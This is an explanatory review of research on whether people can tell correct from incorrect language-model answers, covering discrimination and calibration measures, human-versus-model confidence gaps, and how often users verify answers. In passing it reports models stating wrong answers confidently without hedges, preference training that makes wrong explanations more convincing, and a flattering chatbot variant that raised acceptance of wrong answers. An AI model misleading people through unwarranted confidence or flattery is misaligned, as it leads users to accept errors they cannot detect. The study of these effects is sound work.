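# Can users tell correct from incorrect language model answers?

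## What does it mean to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT let the public ask these models questions and get answers in fluent prose. Some of the answers are wrong, and researchers call the plausible wrong ones hallucinations. Few people check every answer, so they often have to judge which ones to believe from what is on the screen. Psychologists and computer scientists measure how well people do this by showing them answers the researchers know to be right or wrong and asking how likely each one is to be right.

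In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in autumn. Anyone who saw all three dates would know that at least two were wrong, but a person who asks once sees only one. That person can read the answer and any explanation that comes with it, and compare them with what they already know. They can't see what the model would have answered on other attempts, or how often it answers questions of this kind correctly.

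Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect language models to state precise but wrong dates. Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a developer who tunes a model to such tests ends up with a model that makes specific guesses.

The wording of an answer also reveals little about whether it is correct. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models responded to about a third of the truncated questions by asking for clarification or refusing to answer. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models were told to answer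 "accurately and concisely", which may have removed a few hedges, though many ordinary users also want short answers.

### What "trust" runs together

Trust in chatbots covers several things that can vary independently. In *Trust in automation*, a review concerned with autopilots and industrial controllers, Lee and See distinguished how well a person's trust matches a machine's capabilities from how finely it differentiates between greater and lesser capability. The distinction becomes exact for questions that have a right answer, because a reader can estimate the probability that each of the model's answers is correct and the experimenter can check the estimates against the right answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) call this estimate, formed from the text alone, human confidence.

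People who complain about overtrust usually mean that readers' average confidence is too high. Confidence can also be judged by its calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. If a reader is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they rate at 70% are correct. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a reader writes "60%" beside every answer. These ratings are perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the answers rated 60% are right. But they have no discrimination. Right and wrong answers get the same rating, so the reader knows how often the model is wrong but can't tell which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same case to make this point about confidence scores computed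 from models.

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes the reverse case, in which a person answers 60% of the questions on a general-knowledge test correctly. She rates each of her correct answers 90% likely to be correct and each of her errors 80%. Her average confidence is 86%, well above her accuracy, but anyone who knew her habits could use her ratings to find every error. A third reader might rate a random half of a 60%-accurate model's answers 100% and the other half 20%. That reader's average confidence would be 60%, equal to the model's accuracy, but both calibration and discrimination would be poor.

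### Putting numbers on discrimination and calibration

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve" (many authors write AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. To compute it, pair every correct answer with every incorrect answer and count:

AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher rating + half the tied pairs) ÷ (all pairs)

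Suppose a reader rates three correct answers at 90, 80 and 70, and two incorrect answers at 85 and 60. Matching each correct answer with each incorrect one makes six pairs. The 90 is higher than both incorrect ratings, while the 80 and the 70 are higher only than the 60. The correct answer therefore has the higher rating in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

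Without half credit for ties, a reader who always writes "60%" would score 0, the same as a reader who gets every pair backwards. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives this result if taken literally, because it counts only strict wins. With half credit, the reader who always writes "60%" scores 0.5, which is the right score for someone who supplies no information.

The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. If the reader above took 30 points off every rating, the AUC would still be 0.67. The woman in Fleming and Lau's example has an AUC of 1.

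Sadi and colleagues sorted answers by their wording into hedged, qualified and assertive, and found that this separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is a useful warning, but most errors come without one. An AUC of 0.7 is a good deal better than chance but still a poor basis for removing nearly all errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUC of 0.71 for a model that is wrong on a quarter of its questions. Withholding the least confident answers to bring the errors down to 5% would also remove 52% of the correct answers. At an AUC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95.

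The measure also requires enough errors, since each pair contains one. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) computed AUCs from 33 models' stated confidence in their own answers to exam questions. One model's AUC on humanities questions was 0.818, but it was based on three errors, and the 95% interval ran from 0.706 to 0.972.

For calibration the common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups with similar ratings, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these distances with larger groups counting for more:

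ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of ten answers and 50% confident in each of another ten. Seven of the answers at 90% are correct, a distance of 0.20, and six of those at 50% are correct, a distance of 0.10. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15, where 0 is perfect. The reader is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but the ECE does not show the direction of these errors. Comparing only the averages would hide most of the error, because mean confidence is 70% and the model is right on 65% of the questions.

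Calibration depends on both the reader and the questions. The reader who always writes "60%" has an ECE of zero on the questions above, but the same reader would have an ECE of 0.30 on easier questions that the model gets right 90% of the time.

### Accepting and rejecting

Outside the laboratory, people seldom state the probability that an answer is correct. They either use the answer or don't, so they can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is judging an incorrect answer to be correct, and false rejection is judging a correct answer to be incorrect. Research on decision aids has other names for much the same errors. For example, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses "over-reliance" for accepting a wrong recommendation and "under-reliance" for rejecting a right one.

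Here is how a moderately perceptive reader might deal with 100 answers, of which 90 are correct:

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | 72 (correct acceptance) | 18 (false rejection) |
| **Answer is incorrect** | 3 (false acceptance) | 7 (correct rejection) |

This reader catches seven in ten errors and judges 79 answers correctly. Someone who accepts every answer without reading it judges 90 correctly. The second person therefore has a higher percentage of correct judgments, despite catching no errors.

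The cause is the base rate, the share of the model's answers that are incorrect, which is 10% here. If it rose to 50% and both readers kept their habits, the perceptive reader would be right on 75 answers in 100, and the reader who accepts everything would be right on 50. The two score equally at a base rate of about 22%, and below that, accepting everything scores higher. So when a model is accurate, a high rate of correct judgments is no evidence that people can spot its errors. Accepting everything may even be the sensible policy where mistakes do little harm. But if a false acceptance does five times as much harm as a false rejection, accepting everything does 50 units of harm on the original 100 answers, while the perceptive reader's judgments do 33.

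Accepting everything is an extreme case of response bias, a general tendency to accept or doubt answers regardless of whether they are correct. Anything that makes people more suspicious will reduce false acceptances, but it may do so only by making them reject more answers of every kind, including correct ones. Checking whether people have become better at telling the two apart therefore requires measuring how often they accept correct answers as well as incorrect ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) does this for several kinds of explanation, comparing each with a condition in which people saw only the solution. Only one kind increased both acceptance of correct answers and rejection of incorrect ones.

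Confusing bias with discrimination has led to contradictory conclusions about whether people rely on AI too much or too little. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that people working with an AI system often do worse than the system would alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet researchers who examine the same experiments find that most of the loss comes from people following wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. The paper resolves this by looking at cases in which the person and the system disagree, and comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who sides with the system equally often but on the best occasions. Any loss against this ideal is a loss of discrimination, which can occur even when the person follows advice at the right rate. The rest of the shortfall comes from siding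 with the system too often or too rarely.

A reader can turn ratings into verdicts by picking a cut-off and accepting every answer rated at or above it. With the five ratings from before, a reader who sets the cut-off at 80 accepts two of the three correct answers and one of the two incorrect ones. At 70, the reader accepts all three correct answers and still only one incorrect one, and at 60 the reader accepts everything. The "curve" in AUC plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted, for every possible cut-off. The area under it here is 0.67, the same figure that the six pairs gave. Response bias changes the reader's position on the curve but not the area under it.

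Psychologists have long studied metacognition, the ability to recognise one's own successes and failures, by asking people to rate their confidence in their own judgments. Fleming and Lau quote an early experimenter, Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy rise together on the whole but that confidence "is not a reliable index of accuracy". A person reading a chatbot's answer is judging an answer they did not produce, and has no memory of how hard it was to find, so results about self-assessment may not carry over. The measures still apply, but so do their weaknesses. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 of them and judged none perfect; many depended strongly on how well people performed the underlying task.

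### The model's confidence

We can also score the language model's own confidence. A model assigns a probability to every token (word or fragment) that could come next, and for a multiple-choice question we can calculate its confidence directly from these probabilities. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, describe the standard procedure, which is to take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the point where the answer goes and rescale them to sum to one. The letter with the largest share is the model's answer, and its share is the model confidence. For short written answers, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model whether its own proposed answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

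Ordinary chat interfaces do not display these numbers. Developers could request them from some companies, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains, but that access has been shrinking. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google withdrew them from its Gemini models starting with 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI cut the number of alternatives it returns for each token from 20 to 5 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. The same paper reports that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

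Steyvers and colleagues give a made-up example of what a reader may be missing. The correct answer is A, but the model picks C with a confidence of 0.46, and a reader who sees only the explanation for C puts the chance that it is correct at 0.95. Over a set of questions, the discrimination gap is the AUC of model confidence minus the AUC of human confidence, and the calibration gap is the ECE of human confidence minus the ECE of model confidence. Both gaps are positive when the model's probabilities contain information about its errors that readers don't get from the text. UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, quoted Steyvers on the "disconnect" between what the models know and what people think they know.

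## How well do people do, compared with the model's own confidence?

Steyvers and colleagues measured both gaps by having people and models rate the same answers. The multiple-choice part of their first experiment used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. They gave its 14,042 test questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose. They kept 350 questions for each model, 35 from each of ten topics, selected so that the model's confidence was spread roughly evenly from low to high. A third model answered short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA, and the researchers kept 336 of them, again spreading confidence roughly evenly. They call this model GPT-4o, although their methods section lists gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model.

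After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it that answer in a second prompt and asked for an explanation. One question was what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, then explained its choice in a paragraph about inelastic collisions and the conservation of momentum.

The participants, native English speakers living in the United States, saw each question with its explanation but not the model's probabilities. Forty-one people rated GPT-3.5, 39 rated PaLM 2 and 42 rated GPT-4o mini. Each person estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct for 40 questions covering all levels of model confidence. They then picked their own answer if the question was multiple-choice, but gave only the estimate for trivia questions, where the researchers told them not to look up the answers.

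| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model accuracy on the questions used** | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| **Human AUC** | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| **Model AUC** | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| **Discrimination gap** | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.189 |
| **Human ECE** | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| **Model ECE** | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| **Calibration gap** | 0.160 | 0.137 | 0.024 |

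Given one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random, the average participant would rate the correct one higher about 59 or 60 times in 100, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50. The models' probabilities rank the correct one higher 75 to 78 times. Participants' advantage over chance was therefore between a third and two-fifths of the models' advantage.

If the ratings of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, a reader with an AUC of 0.59 who accepts 80% of the correct answers will also accept about 70% of the incorrect ones. Using a score with an AUC of 0.75 to accept the same share of correct answers would let through about 45% of the incorrect ones, which is still far from safe.

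On the multiple-choice questions, people were poorly calibrated mainly because they were overconfident. Steyvers and colleagues computed an overconfidence error, which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy and multiplies each excess by the confidence. It was 0.220 for people reading GPT-3.5's answers and 0.229 for those reading PaLM 2's. Multiplying by confidence can only lower the result, so overconfidence must account for nearly all of their calibration error (0.264 and 0.291). Both models were also overconfident, but less so, at 0.064 and 0.098.

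On the trivia questions, by contrast, GPT-4o mini's probabilities were somewhat too low, its readers were less overconfident than the others, and the two calibration errors nearly matched. But the discrimination gap was widest here. Comparing calibration alone would have made these readers seem almost as good at judging the answers as the model's probabilities were.

### Where the information gets lost

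A discrimination gap can arise because the explanation contains few signs of the model's uncertainty or because readers overlook the signs it does contain. The experiment can't separate the two, because it doesn't measure how well an ideal reader could do with the same text. The human AUC is only a lower bound on how well someone could tell correct from incorrect answers using the text and what the participants already knew.

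Other studies suggest that much of the information in a model's internal confidence is lost before anyone reads the answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the probability a model gave to its answer with the confidence it stated when asked, using about 2,500 American medical exam questions. The probabilities had AUCs from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini, a small model, to 0.87 for GPT-4o. Stated confidence had a lower AUC in every model, ranging from 0.51, which is close to chance, to 0.70.

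*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear predictor, trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output), could estimate how often the model would answer a question correctly. The pattern in the activations that encodes accuracy was nearly at right angles to the one that encodes stated confidence. A model may therefore base its stated confidence on something largely separate from its internal information about accuracy.

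Few users ask for a confidence rating, so the wording that models use by default matters more. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small program on people's ratings of phrases such as "I guess the answer is" and used it to turn the hedges in an answer into a score. They applied it to short factual questions from three datasets. For gpt-5-mini, gpt-oss-120b and a large Qwen3 model, the default wording had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.68 in eight of nine cases. The ninth was 0.76, for gpt-5-mini on the hardest dataset. Refusals may have raised it, because the method counts "I don't know" as zero confidence. When the researchers asked gpt-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b for a number instead, the AUCs were 0.71 to 0.81. That is much better than in the medical study, so models don't always lose the information when they state their confidence,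 though their default wording usually leaves most of it out.

Sadi and colleagues found little sign that models hedge more when they have to guess what a question is about. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to questions with the subject removed and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to the truncated questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

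Longer text doesn't necessarily help. *CoRA* (2026) tested whether surface features of a model's written reasoning predict a correct answer. Many of the AUCs on medical and science questions were between 0.50 and 0.60, though the features were more predictive for mathematical reasoning. The participants' 0.59 is about what we would expect if they judged by wording alone.

A reader who knows some mechanics can still check an explanation's claims about the carts. There may also be patterns that a reader without that knowledge could learn. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, built a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It reached an AUC of 0.84 on questions the model answered from memory. Programs given only text came within a few points after training on the same labelled examples. They fell well behind on new sets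 of questions, and sharply on the hardest ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to surface correlations that don't transfer. The text-only programs may have learnt which sorts of question this model tends to get wrong. A regular user might learn some of that over months, but a participant seeing a model's answers for the first time could not.

When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to model confidence in a second experiment, human AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. Together with the studies of wording, this suggests that lay readers of default explanations are limited more by the text than by their own ability to judge it. A specialist reading the same explanations might score above 0.59.

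### Why the text may sound surer than the model is

Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures, neither of which they tested. One is that training on human preferences may lead a model to write convincingly whether or not its answer is right. In this training, developers ask people which response to a prompt they prefer and adjust the model to write more like the preferred ones, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

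*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this conjecture. The researchers took versions of one open model, Tulu3.1-8B, from before and after a stage of preference training, and had three other language models judge their answers to grade-school arithmetic problems. The judges accepted some wrong answers when they saw only the answer. When they also saw the explanation, they rejected 72% of these wrong answers from the model before preference training, but only 60% from the model after it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training made wrong explanations more convincing. This fits the conjecture, but the judges were not people. Training also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so the later errors may simply have been subtler.

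According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training with human feedback worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities, possibly because the automated scorers used in such training give higher scores to confident responses. The calibration gap is therefore an awkward target for improvement, because it shrinks when the model's calibration gets worse, even if readers' judgement doesn't improve.

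The other conjecture is that because a language model writes token by token, it is most likely to follow an answer with an argument for that answer. Steyvers and colleagues compare this to the way people overrate an option after choosing it.

Their procedure probably strengthened any such effect. The second prompt contained the words "The answer you give is", followed by the answer and an instruction to explain it. Nothing in the prompt encouraged the model to express doubt, and the model could not reason before settling on an answer. An ordinary chat reply might show more uncertainty than these explanations did.

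Later work on stated confidence lends the idea some support. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, presented either as the model's own answer or as the user's. Only one option can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. The totals averaged roughly 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the options were presented as the user's answers, and 198% to 315% when they were presented as the model's own. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that models' stated confidence predicted whether they would later decline to answer a question better than it predicted whether their answer was correct. Token probabilities, after a correction for calibration, predicted both about equally well. Both results concern ratings, though, and an explanation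 could be one-sided for other reasons.

### How far the numbers travel

The choice of questions affects every result in the table. The researchers chose questions that spread model confidence evenly, so the sample includes far more doubtful answers than a user would normally see. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the original 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 selected. Its AUC was 0.85 on the full set and 0.78 on the selection. GPT-3.5 also did a little better on the full set, with an AUC of 0.78, and PaLM 2 did a little worse, with 0.73. The selection therefore did not generally inflate the models' AUCs. Its effect on the human AUC is unknown. People might also do better on an ordinary mix, because it contains more easy questions to which they know the answer.

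Choosing questions by the model's confidence makes the calibration comparison less fair to people than to the model. It should leave the share of correct answers at each confidence level about the same, but it changes how often the model is right overall, which readers had to guess. Someone who knew that GPT-4o mini gets 85% of such trivia right and wrote "85%" beside every answer would have had an ECE of 0.22 on the 336 questions, worse than the actual participants' 0.165. But in the multiple-choice results, the selection lowered accuracy by only eight points for GPT-3.5 and one for PaLM 2, much too little to explain people's calibration errors of 0.26 and 0.29.

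The participants also knew little about the subjects. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. The model was right on 39% of the questions where they overrode it, compared with about half overall, so they had some sense of when it was likely to be wrong. But their replacement answers were right only 33% of the time. Those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not detectably better at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

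How well a model's confidence separates correct from incorrect answers also depends on how that confidence is measured. The 0.781 for GPT-4o mini comes from the model's true-or-false check on its own answers. Tao and colleagues tried the same kind of self-check on gpt-oss-120b and got AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.56, while a score based on the probabilities of the words in the answer reached 0.71 to 0.81. With a different method, the gap in discrimination between people and the model could have vanished or reversed. The subject matters too. One of the 33 models that Cacioli tested on MMLU had an AUC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science. The model figures in the table are still typical. Yona and colleagues cite an average of 0.79 over 30 pairings of model and task, for a method that asks a question repeatedly and checks whether the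 answers agree in meaning.

All three models are old, and no one appears to have compared human and model AUCs on the same answers for a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap has since widened or narrowed. The newer studies of people measure something slightly different.

Some studies ask people to judge their own answers. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants took a six-item test and rated their confidence in each response. Average AUCs were 0.70 to 0.75 in three of the groups, well above the 0.59 for judging a model's answers. People can remember how hard a question felt when they answered it themselves, which may explain part of the difference. These figures are rough because each is based on six items and excludes the more than 40% of participants who got everything right or everything wrong. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately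 assess their own competence* describes a study in which people solved problems with an AI system's help and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Other studies count correct judgments. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people responded correctly about 71% to 81% of the time when the model's output was correct, and much less often when it was wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people with more trust in chatbots did worse when the chatbot's answer was incorrect. A general tendency to accept the model's answers could produce both results, so neither shows how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

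In a study by Zhu and colleagues, nineteen undergraduates who had passed a screening test in mathematics and English judged a language model's answers to competition problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The students' accuracy was 83.6% when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation, so the explanations did not help. For yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of incorrect answers rejected. With equal numbers of each, that average equals the accuracy, so the students' AUC was about 0.84 when they saw only the answer. The sample is tiny, and there is no measure of the model's confidence for comparison. But these students could work the problems out for themselves, and they told correct answers from incorrect ones far better than people who largely had to trust an explanation of unfamiliar material.

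## Do people catch wrong answers when they are free to check?

Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment had little besides an explanation and their own knowledge to help them judge an answer. Most chatbot users can also open a search engine, and many chatbots link to their sources. If people used these to catch errors, their poor judgment of an answer from its text would matter much less.

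In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 and links to sources. Each participant saw three correct answers and three wrong ones, assigned to the questions at random. For example, one question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's correct answer was bottlenose dolphins and its wrong one was Asian elephants. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other site or chatbot. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

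When the chatbot was right, a typical participant chose its answer about 70% of the time. When it was wrong, they still chose its answer about 44% of the time and chose the correct option only about 23% of the time, so many people who rejected a wrong answer picked another wrong one. These percentages are converted from the paper's regression estimates for an average participant, so the raw shares will differ somewhat. If we treat each choice as accepting or rejecting the chatbot's answer, the AUC is about 0.63. That is barely above the 0.59 for Steyvers and colleagues' participants, though the comparison is loose because the questions were different.

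### Most people checked everything or nothing

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary website (anything other than a chatbot or an AI-written search summary) for each of the six questions, and 63 opened none for any question. Only 54 opened one for some questions but not others. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards how participants had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions.

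These participants did not check efficiently, which would have meant looking up wrong answers more often than correct ones. The odds that they opened an ordinary website were almost the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong (odds ratio 1.02). The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.7, so a modest preference for checking wrong answers is still possible.

Trust in chatbots predicted checking far better. People whose trust was about one point higher on a seven-point scale had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening an ordinary website. People were also somewhat more likely to open one if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Knowledge of AI terms made no detectable difference to whether people checked, although those who knew more did better when the chatbot was wrong.

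Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people brought with them, but they measured it at the end. By then, people who checked could have learned that the chatbot was often wrong, which may have lowered the trust they reported. The difficulty ratings have the same problem, because participants gave them after answering each question. The all-or-nothing pattern in the page logs is stronger evidence that checking depends mostly on the person.

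*Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a formal model of how people check an assistant's claims, assumes that when checking is optional, people check more often if the assistant seems less reliable. Someone who follows that rule may still not know which of the assistant's answers to check.

Ordinary users probably check less than these participants did. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed knew the extension was logging the pages they visited, and they saw a search button with every question.

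### Did checking help?

Participants who opened more AI pages (other chatbots or AI-written search summaries) were more accurate, but those who opened more ordinary websites were not. Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting another AI to verify answers.

The result is a correlation, because participants decided for themselves whether to consult another AI. Those who make a habit of it may be more careful, or better at weighing one answer against another. The researchers compared participants with each other, and also compared each participant's questions with one another. They found the link only between participants. Participants were no more accurate than usual on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. This suggests that the second opinions themselves didn't improve accuracy, but people may seek more opinions on harder questions, which would hide a benefit.

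Consulting a second AI also showed little sign of helping people catch errors. People who opened more AI pages were more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when it was correct, but when it was wrong, they were not detectably more or less likely to find the correct answer.

The test of web search was unusually hard. The researchers looked for questions on which sources conflict, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, which a Wikipedia page ranked higher. Anyone who searched could easily find a page that supported the chatbot's answer, and participants most often said they chose an answer because sources agreed on it. Search would presumably help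 more on a question with an undisputed answer, such as the date of a battle.

Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

Only 1% of the ordinary websites participants opened came from the chatbot's own links. Using those links more might have helped them catch wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, and that they looked for sources to verify details.

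Half of Yazan and colleagues' participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same answers but added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The warm version did not change how often people checked, but it multiplied their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by 2.1 and with a correct answer by 1.9. The researchers emphasise the effect on wrong answers because the effect on correct answers narrowly missed statistical significance. The two effects are similar in size, though, as we would expect if warmth produces a response bias, making people readier to accept any answer.

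### When the evidence is already on the page

People may fail to check because searching takes effort. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) removed that effort in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* by showing people the evidence. They asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Half of the claims were true, and all were written to fool readers. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Three other groups also saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's (then GPT-3.5) verdict and explanation, or both. A fifth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim.

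ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims. The table shows the share of claims that people judged correctly when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim only** | 61% | 49% |
| **Wikipedia passages** | 79% | 54% |
| **ChatGPT's explanation** | 87% | 35% |
| **Passages and explanation** | 87% | 43% |
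| **ChatGPT's arguments for both sides** | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people who read ChatGPT's explanation were right 74% of the time, and people who read the passages were right 73% of the time. The explanation took them one minute per claim and the passages took two and a half, so on average, relying on ChatGPT seems to save time without reducing accuracy. The explanation did harm only on claims ChatGPT got wrong, where people who read it did worse than chance and worse than people who had no help.

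They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they do not seem to have examined the wrong ones more closely. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. When people rejected a wrong explanation, they most often said that it contradicted itself.

People who saw the explanation accepted 87% of the right verdicts and rejected 35% of the wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.61. Adding the passages raised the AUC only to 0.65, a difference that could be due to chance with groups this small. People who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages. But the passages didn't help much with these claims, since people who saw only the passages judged just 54% of them correctly.

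Showing people arguments for both sides helped them judge claims that ChatGPT's ordinary verdict got wrong, but it lowered their accuracy by 14 points on claims the verdict got right, which made up nearly four-fifths of the total.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they compared search through a language model with traditional search. People using the language model finished sooner, and their decisions were about as accurate when it was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

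### How often people check in everyday use

Surveys suggest that people check some answers and accept many others unchecked. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported double-checking chatbot answers to a moderate degree, but their replies indicated that they did so inconsistently. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

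Browsing records are better evidence because they don't depend on what people remember. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used a month of records from 900 US adults, whose Google searches produced 12,593 pages with an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Even if every click on a page with a summary was an attempt to check it, people made that attempt on fewer than one visit in ten. They may have checked in other ways, such as by searching again, and many summaries presumably needed no checking.

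We cannot tell from the records whether the summaries caused people to click less, because Google shows them more often for long searches and for questions, which people may treat differently even without a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also finds that people very rarely click the cited sources, and warns against drawing causal conclusions. More direct evidence comes from an experiment on medical questions that Yazan and colleagues cite, in which people with access to an AI system checked significantly less than people without it, and also did worse.

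Chat transcripts also contain signs of checking. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to label about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations for the user's skill with AI and for failures of any kind, including misunderstandings as well as factual errors. In their main results, which exclude two unusual batches of conversations, 24% of the least skilled users' conversations contained a failure, and 86% of those failures passed without any visible sign that the user had noticed. Among the most skilled users, 64% of conversations contained a failure, but only 22% of those failures passed without such a sign.

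The contrast shrinks when we count all conversations. Unnoticed failures occurred in about 21% of the least skilled users' conversations and 14% of the most skilled users'. The contrast is also somewhat circular, because the labelling model rated skill partly by whether users questioned the AI's output, and questioning it makes failures visible.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude. Users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude produced something like a document or code. Work that looks finished may discourage checking, but these users may have tested the code or checked the document outside the chat, where Anthropic could not observe them.

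People who doubt an answer do not always check it. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a diary study of people using ChatGPT or Google, has a separate category for entries in which someone said they intended to verify information but did not. One participant doubted an answer's accuracy because the information behind it was probably from 2023.

### Deciding what to check

Chatbot responses contain too many factual claims for anyone to check them all. *WildClaims* (2025) extracted 121,905 claims from 7,587 responses, or about 16 per response. Participants in Si and colleagues' study needed two and a half minutes per claim, even with passages already in front of them. At that rate, checking a single response would take about 40 minutes. Most of the claims in *WildClaims* aren't worth checking, but between 18% and 76% of the conversations, depending on how such claims are counted, contained at least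 one that was. In many of those conversations, the user had asked for creative writing or editing rather than facts, and might not think to check any.

So people have to choose. A check is worth making when the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the harm a missed error would do, exceeds the cost of the check. If a check takes three minutes and a missed error would waste an hour, it is worth checking any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. (This assumes that the check always reveals the error; if it sometimes fails, the threshold is higher.)

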